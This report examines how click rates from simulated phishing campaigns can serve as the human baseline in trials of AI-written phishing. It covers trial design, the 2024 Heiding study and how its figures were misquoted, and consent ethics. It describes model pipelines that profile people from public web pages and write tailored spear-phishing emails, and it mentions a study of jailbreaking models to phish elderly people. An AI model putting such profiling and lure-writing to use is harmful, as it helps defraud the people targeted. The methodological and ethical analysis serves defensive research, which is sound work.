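# Measured phishing click rates as the human baseline for testing whether language models make phishing more successful

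## What a phishing click rate measures and what an AI trial needs from it

Phishing is fraud in which someone sends a message under a false name or with a false story to try to get the reader to click a link, open a file or type in a password. Most of it arrives by email, but it also comes by text message, telephone and QR code. The message is called the lure, and its pretext, such as an expiring password or a request from a supervisor, is called the lure theme. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write all of a lure's wording. *SoK*, a survey by Chen, Wu and colleagues of phishing written by these models, divides a lure into its pretext, the action the sender wants, the cues that press the reader to comply (often a deadline) and whatever makes the action possible, such as a link.

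Generic phishing sends the same text to many people. Personalised phishing, also called spear phishing, tailors the message to one recipient, using details of their job or interests. A person used to have to spend time on each message, which helps explain why spear phishing is rare. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, reports that the security company Barracuda Networks put it at 0.1% of phishing emails but linked it to 66% of data breaches. If a language model can do the research and writing, spear phishing may become more common.

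Many organisations run simulated phishing campaigns, in which they send harmless test lures to their own employees or members and record what they do. The usual headline figure is the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. Years of such campaigns have produced many click rates for lures that people wrote. A study of whether AI makes phishing more successful could use one of these rates as its human baseline, the result for human-written lures against which the model's result is judged. Whether that is sound depends on what the campaign counted and who received the messages.

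### One test message, from sending to reporting

Czybik and colleagues ran their study inside the phishing training of TU Braunschweig, a German university. One of their lures, which shows the whole chain, was a generic, human-written imitation of a password-reset notice, adapted from a template the university had already used in training.

The researchers sent the test message to 2,166 addresses, some of which no longer worked, and delivery reports confirmed 1,918 arrivals. The university had set its spam filter to let the test messages through. That is sensible if the aim is to study people, but the click rate doesn't account for the filter, which a real phishing email would have to get past before anyone could click.

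The next stage is opening the message, which campaign software usually infers from the loading of a small remote image. Some mail programs block such images and others load them automatically, so opening is the least reliable measure in the sequence. Clicks are more reliable. Each link in the Braunschweig messages contained its own random string, so the server could match a visit to a message without displaying anyone's name. Security software also follows links, which is one of several counting problems that need separate treatment. The lure drew 79 clicks.

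In Braunschweig the exercise ended with the click, which opened a page explaining that the email was an exercise and how to recognise the next one. Other campaigns show an imitation login page to see who would enter a password. Entering a password is closer to the harm, because a click alone often does the victim none. Recipients can also report the message to the security team at any stage, even after clicking. A warned security team can remove the remaining copies, so a lure that attracts many clicks and fast reports may be less useful to an attacker than one that attracts fewer clicks and no reports.

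Those 79 clicks make a click rate of 3.6% over messages sent and 4.1% over messages delivered. Both are correct. The rate over messages sent is a product:

clicks ÷ sent = (delivered ÷ sent) × (opened ÷ delivered) × (clicks ÷ opened)

The body of the lure can affect only the last factor. The sender's name and the subject line affect the middle one, and dead addresses and mail servers largely determine the first. Two lures can therefore differ in click rate for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. A rate published without its denominator is hard to use.

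### Why recipients should not know

All this assumes that recipients do not know when the message arrives that it is a test. People skim their work email to see what they need to do, whereas participants in a study on emails have a reason to look for a trick. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) recruited volunteers who knew that the study concerned emails and sent them several messages within a few days. It cautions that this may have made them warier than in ordinary life and lowered the measured susceptibility, but it did not measure by how much. Knowing about the study could conceivably also raise the click rate, since a person who is sure that a link is harmless has little reason not to click it.

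People in a phishing test can be more or less unaware of it. A week before the first lures went out, all the Braunschweig staff were told that a campaign was coming, but not when. They were also asked to delete suspicious messages and not to click even if they guessed that it was the exercise. The university's administration and personnel council insisted on this, and Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that it introduced a bias. The debriefing, in which recipients learn that they were part of a test and why, came a week after the last lure.

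Forewarning participants probably makes the absolute click rate too low as an estimate of what real attackers would get. A comparison between two kinds of lure can still be valid if the extra caution lowers both click rates by the same proportion, but it may not. If training has taught people to distrust password resets, and only the human-written lure uses that theme, the warning will lower that lure's click rate more and make the model look more effective by comparison.

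### What random assignment is for

A trial needs at least two arms, groups that receive different kinds of lure. One is the control, which shows how the same sort of people, in the same weeks, respond to a lure written without a model. Random assignment means that chance decides who goes into which arm. This spreads departments, job types, heavy and light email users and people on holiday roughly evenly across the arms, so in a large enough trial a difference in clicks that is too big for luck must come from what the arms received. A control is concurrent if its human-written lures go out at the same time as the model's, to randomly chosen members of the same population. A click rate from an earlier or different campaign is a historical control, which lacks this balance because chance did not decide who was in which campaign.

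The Braunschweig study personalised its lures with public information about each person, but the researchers could link such information to the addresses of only 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. The other 3,731 could receive only generic lures. Comparing these two groups would have mixed the effect of the lure with differences between the people, because employees with a web presence may well differ in their work and in how much mail they get from strangers. So the researchers drew 600 people at random from those with public information and sent them generic lures as well. They also drew 100 at random to receive personalised lures that a person wrote by hand.

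Chen and colleagues repeat a widely circulated industry estimate that AI-enabled phishing operations reached click-through rates of up to 54%, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. This compares a maximum with a typical value. Nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the model unless both kinds of campaign targeted similar people and used similar themes.

### Three questions that look like one

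"Does AI make phishing more successful?" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own trial.

A text comparison randomly assigns recipients to human-written or model-written lures and measures which draw more clicks. An uplift trial randomises the writers, so that some work with a model and some without, and measures how much the model raises the success of comparable writers. Most of the experience with this design comes from other fields. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams. They spread prior experience with language models evenly over three groups, and compared a pre-release model with what people can already find on the internet. That baseline matters for phishing too,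 because a writer without a model still has a search engine and other people's templates. *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025) describes a small phishing version with 30 novices, but it measured task completion and time, so its results don't show whether anyone would have clicked.

The remaining question is how many clicks an attacker gets for the same labour or money. Neither of the other designs measures this unless someone also records the hours worked.

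An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose experienced security testers write personalised lures, every message arrives, and each arm of the trial has 500 recipients.

| Question | What the trial compares | Result (clicks over messages delivered) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | Lures by testers; lures by a model, unedited | 60 clicks (12%); 45 clicks (9%) | The model's text does worse |
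| Uplift trial | Ten testers without a model; ten with one; 50 lures each | 60 clicks (12%); 60 clicks (12%) | The model makes no difference |
| Clicks per hour of labour | 50 hours of writing by hand; 5 hours of setting up the model | 1.2 per hour; 9 per hour | The model does 7.5 times better |

These results are consistent with each other. The testers who had a model discarded its weaker drafts and did about as well as they would have without it, while the unedited lures were individually less effective but took a tenth of the time. The middle row depends on which people write the lures. If novices got 20 clicks (4%) unaided and 40 (8%) with the model, the model would have doubled their success rate, even though its text still draws fewer clicks than the experienced testers' lures.

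Figures for effort are scarce, but the Braunschweig study has some. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of the 100 hand-written personalised lures, or 11 hours and 40 minutes in all. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, each lure cost nearly $6, while the model's cost about $0.03 each. Of the messages sent, 24% of the hand-written lures and 10% of the model's drew a click, so each click cost about $24 for the hand-written lures and $0.30 for the model's. A fair comparison would also include the hours that people spent building and checking the model's pipeline. Spread over the 3,310 messages that the researchers sent this way, that labour adds much less to the cost of each message than it would over 50, where it might far exceed the other costs.

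### Why developers and governments want to know

Criminals clearly use language models for phishing. Chen and colleagues cite industry reports in which 82.6% of the phishing emails analysed showed signs of AI, and reported losses of more than $10.3 million in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. These figures don't establish whether the same criminals would have done just as well with last year's templates. A developer needs that comparison to decide how strictly a model should refuse. Strict refusals also hinder people who write awareness training. For a government, the three questions point to different policies. Better text would make the advice to look for clumsy wording less useful, uplift for novices would let more people attempt the crime, and a lower cost per click would put more personalised lures in circulation even if no single lure improved.

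Recent system cards from two leading developers, the documents in which companies report a model's tests and risks, concentrate on software when they assess cyber risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places that model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which means it can produce working exploits for unknown flaws across many hardened systems, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or operational effort that an attack requires, which are also the right quantities to measure for phishing. But its cyber tests cover skills such as exploit development and reverse engineering, and none measures how people respond to a message. The card mentions fraud as a type of request that the model should handle safely. The four cyber capability tests in Anthropic's September *System Card*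 (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also all concern exploiting software. Anthropic's November announcement of their successors, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), again named cybersecurity and biology as the areas with special safeguards against misuse. The closest test to a phishing trial in the September card is one of harmful manipulation, in which a version of the model with reduced harmlessness training ran influence campaigns on simulated social media. It scored in the range of the upper risk tier, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the scores were close to the test's ceiling and partly because Claude simulated the targets, and success against them need not carry over to people.

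## Choosing the human comparison

When a model's lures are compared with human-written ones, the choice of humans can matter more than the model. In a 2024 trial that security companies often quote, a model's emails had a click rate about 4.5 times that of a human-written email adapted from spam, and equal to that of one written by phishing researchers.

### Who could write the human lures

The easiest human baseline to obtain is recycled spam, a message that criminals have already sent and that researchers find in an inbox or an online archive. It shows whether a model does better than the fraud people already receive. It is a weak baseline because a criminal who sends millions of copies can make money from a tiny click rate and has little reason to polish the text, and because archives hold only the messages that somebody recognised as phishing. Mail filters may also block the wording,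 so researchers may have to rewrite the message before it can be delivered.

Using an awareness-training template as the human comparison costs almost as little. Security teams and training companies write these lures to teach, and often leave in clues that a careful reader can find. An organisation can compare a model with a template to learn whether employees who cope with its current exercises would also cope with model-written lures, but this comparison is a poor guide to how well people can write phishing messages. The password-reset notice at TU Braunschweig came from such a template.

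A copywriter who writes marketing emails or charity appeals knows how to get a reader to click but has no practice in fraud. If a model beats the template but only matches the copywriter, its advantage is probably just competent writing, which a criminal could already have paid for.

Comparing a model with a phishing expert tests whether the model has caught up with skilled attackers. A model that matched them would give anyone with an account an ability that used to be rare. But experts differ, so a baseline from one expert mostly reflects that person's skill.

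Experts can also spend longer on an email than a criminal realistically could. A time limit makes the comparison closer to real attacks, and the test then shows which writer does better for a given amount of labour. The seven minutes spent on each hand-written lure in Braunschweig were in effect such a limit. An hour would presumably have produced better emails, so the choice of limit affects the result and should be based on an estimate of how long attackers really spend.

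Comparing a model with any of these writers doesn't show what happens when a person gains access to a model. Measuring that requires an uplift trial in which ordinary people write the phishing messages. The group without a model is then the human baseline, and the result applies to people of about the same skill as the participants. Many people now open a chatbot out of habit, so someone has to check that the group without a model really worked without one.

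A text comparison works best with at least two human arms, one typical and one strong, so that the model's result can be compared with both a low and a high human baseline.

### One model result, two human baselines

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) used two such arms. An expanded version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, appeared in *Expert Systems with Applications* in February 2026. The researchers recruited 101 volunteers through flyers and email lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. The volunteers stated their affiliation and field of work. They agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know that these would be phishing lures or that anyone would track their clicks. The researchers then used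 a spreadsheet's randomising function to divide them among four arms.

| Arm | Who wrote the lures | Different texts | Clicks over messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | An unknown spammer, with edits by the researchers | One for the whole arm | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Expert | The researchers | One for the whole arm | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Automated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One for each recipient | 14 of 26 (54%) |
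| Automated with human edits | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two of the researchers | One for each recipient | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most of the counts in the table are reconstructions: they are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages.

The spam arm received an invitation to a paid research workshop. The researchers adapted the email from spam in their own inboxes and toned down the wording until every mail program they tested accepted it. They expected fewer than 5% of recipients to click.

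The researchers wrote a single email for the expert arm, inviting students of any discipline to join research projects. They followed published guidelines on persuasion, including a set by Arun Vishwanath, one of the paper's authors. Everyone in the trial had some tie to a university, so the email suited them, but the researchers doubt it would work as well on a more varied group.

In the automated arm, the researchers' software gathered public information about each volunteer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, wrote each one a separate email. In the last arm, two of the researchers could step in, and they changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by no more than a few words, and corrected the background information for 8%. Both arms produced 14 clicks, so the last arm's click rate was two points higher only because it had fewer volunteers.

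The automated emails did 4.5 times as well as human writing or exactly as well, depending on which human arm is the baseline. The preprint's summary gives both comparisons. In the expert arm, people got a 54% click rate without using a model or tailoring anything to individuals, so a lure doesn't need AI to do that much better than the spam email, which got 12%.

A more ordinary explanation is that the spam email asked readers to pay about $300, whereas the expert email offered the chance of research work. The dates may also have mattered. The spam email printed in the preprint advertises a workshop starting in February 2024, while the printed examples from the expert and automated arms have application deadlines in November 2024. This may be a misprint. But if the spam email was sent in that form alongside the others, the workshop had begun months earlier, and it is surprising that even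 three people clicked.

### How firmly the trial supports "on par"

In the automated arm, 14 of 26 people clicked. The 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of underlying click rates that fit this result reasonably well, is about 35% to 71%. The interval for the expert arm is just as wide. The interval for the difference between the two arms extends about 27 percentage points in either direction, so the model could have been much worse or much better than the researchers. The researchers had calculated that they needed 100 to 125 participants to detect a large effect. That many participants is enough to distinguish a 12% click rate from a 54% one, but showing that two lures are equally good requires far more people.

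The multiple of 4.5 is no more precise, because it depends on three clicks in the spam arm. With two clicks it would have been 7, and with four it would have been 3.5. Allowing for chance, the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 14.

These intervals also don't account for variation between emails. All 24 people in the expert arm received the same email, so the trial measured how well that email did. Another expert, or the same researchers on another day, might have written one that had a click rate of 30% or 70%. Reducing this uncertainty would require testing more emails, rather than sending the same one to more people.

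A formatting mistake makes the expert result even harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 copies, the link ran past the intended words and covered the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the correctly formatted email. Heiding and colleagues point out that with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. They also suggest that a bigger link may be easier to notice, or that a clumsy error may make the sender seem human. The model's 54% looks higher than the 38% for the correctly formatted expert email, but chance could explain that difference too.

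These arms differ in more than the writer, because the model had a profile of each person and the experts wrote one text for everybody. Of the volunteers who replied afterwards, about 40% in both automated arms said that personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert arm and nobody in the spam arm. An equal click rate could therefore mean that the model wrote as well as the experts, or that it wrote less well but compensated with better information. An arm of individually tailored, hand-written emails, like the one in Braunschweig, would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers did time themselves preparing such emails for four people, at about 34 minutes each, so a full arm of 25 would have taken them about 14 hours.

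The automated arm also relied on human skill. The researchers refined the model's instructions through extensive testing, and the final version ran to more than 2,000 characters and included the same persuasion guidelines they used for their own email. They estimated that building the whole system took about 260 hours. The trial could fairly be described as comparing two ways of using the same experts, who wrote an email in one arm and instructions for a model in the other.

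Many volunteers may never have seen the emails. Heiding and colleagues report that only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, meaning they clicked the link or claimed the reward within a week. They conclude that click rates among people who read their email would be higher. That is probably right, but it creates a problem for the comparison. Since 44 people clicked, the 41 inactive volunteers were all among the 57 who did not. Even if all 23 non-clickers in the spam arm were inactive, the other three arms must have contained at least 18 inactive people. On that most cautious assumption, 72% of the active people in those three arms clicked.

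This figure is too high for readers in general, because someone who read the email, ignored it and never claimed the reward counts as inactive. Still, if most people who read the stronger lures clicked on them, a better lure could not have raised the click rate much. The expert and the model could then have tied at 54% simply because nearly everyone who was checking their email clicked on both kinds of lure.

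### The same choice in the cost figures

The human baseline also drives the paper's economic results. Heiding and colleagues estimate what a criminal would earn per hour, after subtracting what the same hour would pay in an honest job:

profit per hour = (click rate × share of clicks that pay × payoff − cost per email) ÷ hours per email − hourly wage

In their middle case for an attacker in the United States, 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful fraud, each fraud brings in $136, and the wage is $34.55 an hour. They allow 30 minutes for each expert email and one minute for each automated one. Compared with an honest job, the expert loses about $31 an hour, while the automated system makes about $66.

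But the expert arm used one text for everyone. If writing it took half an hour in total, the labour came to 75 seconds for each of the 24 recipients, and the same formula gives the expert a profit of about $48 an hour. This removes most of the gap without changing any click rates. The figure of 30 minutes per email would suit an expert who tailors every email, but the trial did not measure a click rate for that approach. The researchers are right that a single text would do worse on a large and varied audience, where people would need to write several. Even so, dividing a cost by a click rate makes sense only if both describe the same human work.

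### An earlier trial with a different result

A year earlier, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that an email written by GPT-4 alone drew fewer clicks than one written by the researchers. The study sent 112 university volunteers an offer of a gift card for a coffee chain. Click rates were 19–28% for an existing phishing email, 30–44% for GPT-4's email, 69–79% for the email that the researchers wrote using Vishwanath's guidelines, and 43–81% for a combination of GPT-4 and the guidelines. The ranges seem to come from the choice of denominator, which nearly doubles the rate for the combination. The lower figure seems to count everyone, and the higher one only people who clicked or answered a later survey.

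This trial was better designed in one respect, because all four arms had the same lure theme, sender and subject line. The theme therefore could not explain the differences between arms, as it might in the 2024 trial. The researchers attribute the change between the two trials to better models. Models did improve, but in 2024 the model also had much longer instructions and a profile of every recipient. The click rate for the experts' emails also fell, from at least 69% to 54%, with a new email and new volunteers, and this drop accounts for part of the model's catching up.

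### How 54% against 12% became AI against humans

Most people who have seen these click rates have seen only two of the four. The preprint, released at the end of November 2024, listed all four in its summary. The Philippine news site Inquirer.net ran an article headlined *AI phishing scams are now more effective than manmade ones*. The article calls the 12% emails "generic" but leaves out the expert arm, whose result contradicts the headline.

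Security companies spread the short version to a wider audience. CrowdStrike (2025) released its annual *Global Threat Report* in February. On a related web page, *How adversaries are using GenAI for social engineering attacks*, the company compared the model's 54% click rate with 12% for "human-crafted phishing attempts". The law firm Morgan Lewis repeated the comparison in August in *Key Takeaways from the CrowdStrike Global Threat Report 2025* (2025), describing the 12% as the rate for "human-generated attempts".

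Microsoft (2025) was more careful in its *Digital Defense Report* that October. It cited the preprint and compared the 54% with "standard attempts", but it too omitted the expert arm. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* quoted "standard attempts" correctly in the article but wrote "human ones" in the headline. TechCabal's *AI writes better scam emails than humans; here's why that matters* (2025) also made the comparison with humans, and it credited the finding to Microsoft's own researchers rather than to the preprint.

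The figure has also grown. In *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), Microsoft wrote of a 450% increase in click-through rates. If this is the same comparison, 450% is an arithmetic error, because 4.5 times as many clicks is an increase of 350%, the figure in the preprint. Chen and colleagues repeat an industry estimate about AI-enabled phishing operations that has the same two numbers. It very likely comes from the same trial, in which case it presents results from 101 volunteers as a fact about criminals.

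In a 2024 trial with 101 university volunteers, emails that a model tailored to each recipient had a click rate of 54%, the same as a single email written by phishing researchers. One adapted spam email had a click rate of 12%.

### A checklist for describing a human baseline

The word "human" left out all of this, so a trial report should describe exactly what the human comparison was. The table lists what to report, with the expert arm of the 2024 trial as an example. The model's arm needs the same description, including who wrote its instructions and how long that took.

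| What to report | Why it matters | Expert arm in the 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the lures | Writers who run the trial know what it is meant to test | The researchers themselves |
| Skill | A novice and a professional tester are both "human" | Phishing researchers, using guidelines that one of them had devised |
| Time, per lure and in total | It affects both quality and cost | 30 minutes per email in the cost analysis, though one text served the whole arm |
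| Information about recipients | Personal details can raise the click rate whoever uses them | Names and a shared tie to universities; the model had individual profiles |
| Tools | Templates, search engines and chatbots all change what a writer can do | Published guidelines on persuasion |
| Incentive | A criminal earns more from a better lure, and a volunteer may not | No payment linked to clicks mentioned |
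| Number of lures and how the researchers chose them | A single text may be unusually good or bad | One text, sent to 24 people, with a faulty link in 11 copies |

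## What may be done without recipients' consent

The click rate on human-written phishing emails is a fair baseline only if the recipients don't know about the test. But research ethics normally requires researchers to explain beforehand what they will do, why, and what could go wrong, and to let people refuse or drop out later. In a phishing trial, this explanation also warns recipients, so asking for consent changes the click rate that the researchers want to measure.

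A trial on unwitting recipients therefore needs someone to decide that they don't have to consent, or that they can consent without knowing exactly what they are agreeing to.

### Waiving consent in the United States

Much American university research on people comes under the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal departments have adopted. The revised version, set out in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), covers research that a federal department carries out, funds or otherwise regulates. The rule therefore doesn't usually cover a company that pays for its own phishing trial.

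Covered studies generally go to an institutional review board, a committee of at least five people, including at least one from outside the sciences and one from outside the institution. The board can waive consent, or let researchers withhold some information from participants, if the study meets all the conditions in the table.

| Condition | What it means for a phishing trial |
|---|---|
| The risk is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations | The link is harmless, so the likelier harms are embarrassment and trouble at work |
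| The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver | A warning would change the result, but volunteers who agree to something vaguer may be an alternative |
| If the researchers use identifiable information, they could not practicably do without it | Counting clicks doesn't require names; personalising a lure does |
| The waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare | A list of clickers that reaches their managers could break this condition |
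| Where appropriate, people get more information afterwards | Researchers should plan a debriefing |

The "daily life" standard for minimal risk is ambiguous. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* describes a field experiment on Twitter users who did not know they were taking part. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology waived consent, and the researchers argued that the risk was minimal because people on Twitter are often misinformed about who runs an account anyway. The same reasoning would justify nearly any phishing test, because criminals already send people fake invoices, threats and job offers. It makes more sense to count only the risks that people ordinarily accept, and leave out what criminals do to them. In a test, the employer may also find out who fell for it, which is a risk that real phishing mostly doesn't carry.

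Researchers who study discrimination have a similar problem, since an employer who knows that a job application is fake will treat it differently. *Do black lives matter to employers?*, which a University of Oxford committee approved, defends deception without consent if no honest design would work, the topic matters to society, and the harm to participants and others is minimal. In a phishing trial, those others include help desk staff, who have to handle the resulting calls.

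The Common Rule also exempts some brief, harmless experiments on adults from most of its requirements. If the researchers deceive participants, the exemption applies only if the participants agreed beforehand to be misled about the study's nature or purpose. A phishing trial could recruit people on those terms, but they would know that the researchers were hiding something. It is also doubtful whether a click counts as the kind of response that HHS has in mind.

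*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapts the ethics behind these rules to computer research, but has no legal force. It keeps the principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 American guidelines on which the Common Rule rests: respect for persons, the basis of consent; beneficence, which means weighing harms against benefits; and justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research. It adds respect for law and the public interest, including openness about methods. Under the report, researchers should also consider people who are not subjects of the study but could be harmed by it, such as a real supervisor whose name appears on a phishing lure.

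### European data protection law and staff councils

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people even if anyone can find it on the web. Whoever collects it needs a lawful basis. Consent is one, but a public body can sometimes rely on its official tasks instead, and a company on its legitimate interests. Researchers must still collect no more than they need. If they get people's details from elsewhere, they must normally inform those people, unless doing so would seriously impair the research.

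Having a lawful basis for handling someone's data doesn't settle whether it is right to deceive them. In Germany, part of that question falls to staff councils, which employees elect. The law generally gives these councils a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour, such as software that records who clicks on a link. But a council agrees on behalf of all the employees it represents, including any who would have refused.

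Some European trials go through ethics review. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* reports a phishing simulation in Norwegian health care, with 819 people in three groups. The hospital, a regional research ethics committee and the national centre for research data cleared it.

### Three ways of getting permission

Heiding and colleagues asked their volunteers to agree to receive targeted marketing emails rather than phishing emails. A review board approved this after checking, among other things, that the study used no more personal information than necessary. Afterwards, everyone received a full debriefing, with advice on resisting phishing and reducing the personal information available about them online.

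This route respects people's choices more than the others do, because everyone who took part had signed up. Still, *The Menlo Report* treats consent for one research purpose as invalid for another, and someone who agrees to marketing emails has not clearly agreed to receive phishing emails or to have a program search the web and write a profile of them. The cover story may also have affected the clicks, since volunteers were expecting emails from the study and may have taken an unfamiliar offer for the marketing they had signed up for.

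*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial run with the security team of a large American university, which already sent its employees a simulated phishing email every month. ("Lateral" phishing appears to come from an account inside the organisation.) The trial sent phishing emails written by GPT-4 and by a communications professional to 9,129 employees. The researchers advised on the design and the templates, and the security team ran the campaign and removed names from the data before handing it over. The university's review board decided that the project fell outside the federal rules and needed no further oversight.

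The paper doesn't explain the board's reasoning. It defends the lack of consent by pointing out that the university ran such tests anyway. But HHS notes that service programmes can include research, and the Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A published comparison of phishing messages written by humans and by models fits that definition well. Private funding can't explain the ruling either, because the paper acknowledges sponsorship from the US Secret Service.

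The board may have relied instead on the definition of a human subject, which applies only if an investigator obtains information by interacting with people or handles private information that identifies them. If the security team sent the emails and the researchers saw only anonymous data, one could argue that the research had no human subjects. That reading is defensible, but it makes the recipients' protection depend on who sends the emails, even when the researchers helped to design them. Another board could easily decide differently.

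The university's own committee of more than eight people, from departments including legal affairs, human resources and research integrity, reviewed and approved the templates. Its members could object to a cruel lure theme, but they were officials of the organisation running the test. Employees who entered data in these exercises also had to complete extra training within two weeks, and their manager received an email if they didn't. More persuasive lures therefore sent more people to training, so the burden of taking part depended on which arm they were randomly assigned to.

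No review board assessed the study by Czybik and colleagues because neither their institute nor TU Braunschweig has one, which they describe as common in Europe. Data protection officers at both institutions approved the research, and the university's security officer and administration reviewed the design. The university's staff council had approved the phishing training as mandatory, so staff could not opt out. They did receive an announcement beforehand, unlike recipients in the American university trial.

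### "Would have been sent regardless"

Czybik and colleagues defend doing without consent by arguing that they added minimal risk, because the generic emails "would have been sent regardless" and they checked all the personalised ones by hand. HHS similarly tells American review boards to count only the risks that research adds, not those of treatment people would have received anyway.

This argument is good for the generic lures. The university had run two campaigns in 2024, one for academic staff and one for everybody else, and both used password themes, as did the human-written lure in the trial. Staff would probably have received a very similar lure even without the trial.

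The argument doesn't cover the personalised lures, and the researchers don't claim it does. Without the study, nobody would have looked up thousands of employees on the web to write to them under a false name. The software searched for each address, downloaded up to five pages about the person and used a language model to turn them into a profile. It did this even for the 600 people in the comparison group who received only a generic lure.

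The researchers report that they read every email before it went out and removed four, apparently because the model had invented something unsuitable. They analysed clicks only as totals, and nobody faced a penalty. They kept the profiles on their own secured servers, to be deleted when the study ended. These safeguards address offensive messages, leaks and punishment at work. They don't address an employee's objection to the profile itself, and the review let a colleague or a stranger see the personal details in each email. Although the profiles were stored locally, each search sent an employee's address to Google.

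People who list their job and publications on a university page expect visitors to read them, but they don't expect their employer to help somebody compile the details into a deception, even though the information is public and criminals can find it too. Heiding and colleagues accept a related objection by the ethicist Thomas Ploug, who argues that AI can combine scattered public facts on a scale that makes new and sensitive predictions possible. They doubt that anyone can prevent this in practice. That is a reason to study the threat, but it doesn't show that the people profiled would have agreed.

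The approval also has a gap because, as Czybik and colleagues describe it, the personnel council approved the mandatory awareness training rather than the research. The data protection officers approved the research, but their job is to protect data. In a future trial, researchers should ask the council separately about profiling. They could also ask staff months in advance whether the security team may use public information about them in exercises, and leave out anyone who declines. Random assignment among the remaining staff would keep the comparison fair, although the result might not apply to people who care more about privacy.

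Privacy also affected which models the researchers could test. Partly because of the university's requirements, they used models that ran on their own machines. They tried ChatGPT only on a small group who had consented, and it produced better profiles. The main trial is therefore weaker evidence of what a criminal who ignored these limits could do.

### Debriefing and harm to recipients

In an earlier experiment at Indiana University in 2005, published in 2007 as *Social Phishing*, Tom Jagatic, Markus Jakobsson and colleagues used social networking sites to identify students' friends, then sent the students messages that seemed to come from those friends. A review board had waived consent. When the researchers revealed the experiment and opened an online forum about it, some participants called it unethical or fraudulent and wanted the researchers punished. The friends whose names appeared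 on the messages had not agreed to take part either.

David Resnik and Peter Finn later defended such experiments in *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018), provided that researchers keep the risks low, protect privacy, debrief people afterwards and let them opt out beforehand. The Braunschweig trial met all of these conditions except the last, which the university's security policy did not allow.

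Debriefing can't replace consent because, as *Honesty in Human Subject Research* argues, nobody can agree to a deception after it has happened. Debriefing can correct a false belief, ease distress, make researchers answer for what they did and let people withdraw their data. Withdrawal conflicts with anonymous counting, because researchers who don't know who clicked can't remove one person's click. A code in each message would let recipients ask for deletion without giving a name. The trial would then have to report how many people withdrew from each arm, since those who clicked may be more likely to withdraw.

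There is little evidence that debriefing itself harms people, though some researchers worry that it does. *The Menlo Report* gives the example of a phishing researcher who might argue that learning of the deception would hurt people more than the malicious act being studied. *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?* reports a randomised trial that found no sign that debriefing harmed people who had unknowingly taken part in research. It also cites earlier work in which about 70% of university students took a practical view of such infringements, while about 30% might be offended, a few of them deeply.

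Neither finding concerns employees fooled by their own organisation. Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 completed it. Some welcomed the exercise, and others called it useless or a waste of time. The researchers think shame may partly explain why only one admitted not checking whether the email was genuine. The response rate was 7%, so the survey can't show how many people were upset.

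### How much a warning changes the click rate

The announcement at Braunschweig protected staff but somewhat distorted the measurement. To estimate by how much, Czybik and colleagues point to an experiment at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, which Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*. In late 2015 the ministry's staff received a test email that claimed their mailbox was full and led to a page asking for a password. What they had received in the preceding weeks depended on their experimental group.

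| Arm | Employees | Before the final lure | Entered a password (over messages sent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,723 | Nothing | 22% |
| Information | 2,740 | Three emailed infographics about phishing | 16% |
| Experience | 2,724 | An earlier test lure, revealed as fake the same day | 14% |
| Both | 2,742 | The earlier lure and the infographics | 13% |

Recipients in the control arm clicked on about a third of the messages sent to them. The infographics lowered that rate by 7 percentage points and the earlier test by 9. The researchers randomised 184 whole work units so that close colleagues would get the same treatment and not tip each other off. But someone in one large division posted an online notice that the first lure was fake, and people in the control arm could read it. After adjusting for differences such as age and gender, excluding that division raised the estimated reduction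 in clicks from 6 to 8 points for the infographics and from 8 to 12 points for the earlier test.

These employees had not consented, and they learned about the experiment only the day after the final lure. After an assessment of the privacy risks, the ministry's top officials approved the experiment in writing and the employees' council was informed. The researchers stored no passwords and analysed anonymous data.

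The Dutch experiment is only indirect evidence about the effect of announcing a test. Its infographics taught staff what phishing looks like, but nobody told them a test was coming. The Braunschweig briefing announced the test and linked to training material, so the Dutch figures can't show how much the briefing lowered the click rate.

Employees in the experience arm had received one fake email and a short explanation, and forty days later they were still less likely to click. If a trial sends each person several lures and explains each one straight away, the explanations will lower the later click rates. It is better to debrief everyone soon after the last lure, as long as nobody is in distress before then.

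### When the same warning goes to every arm

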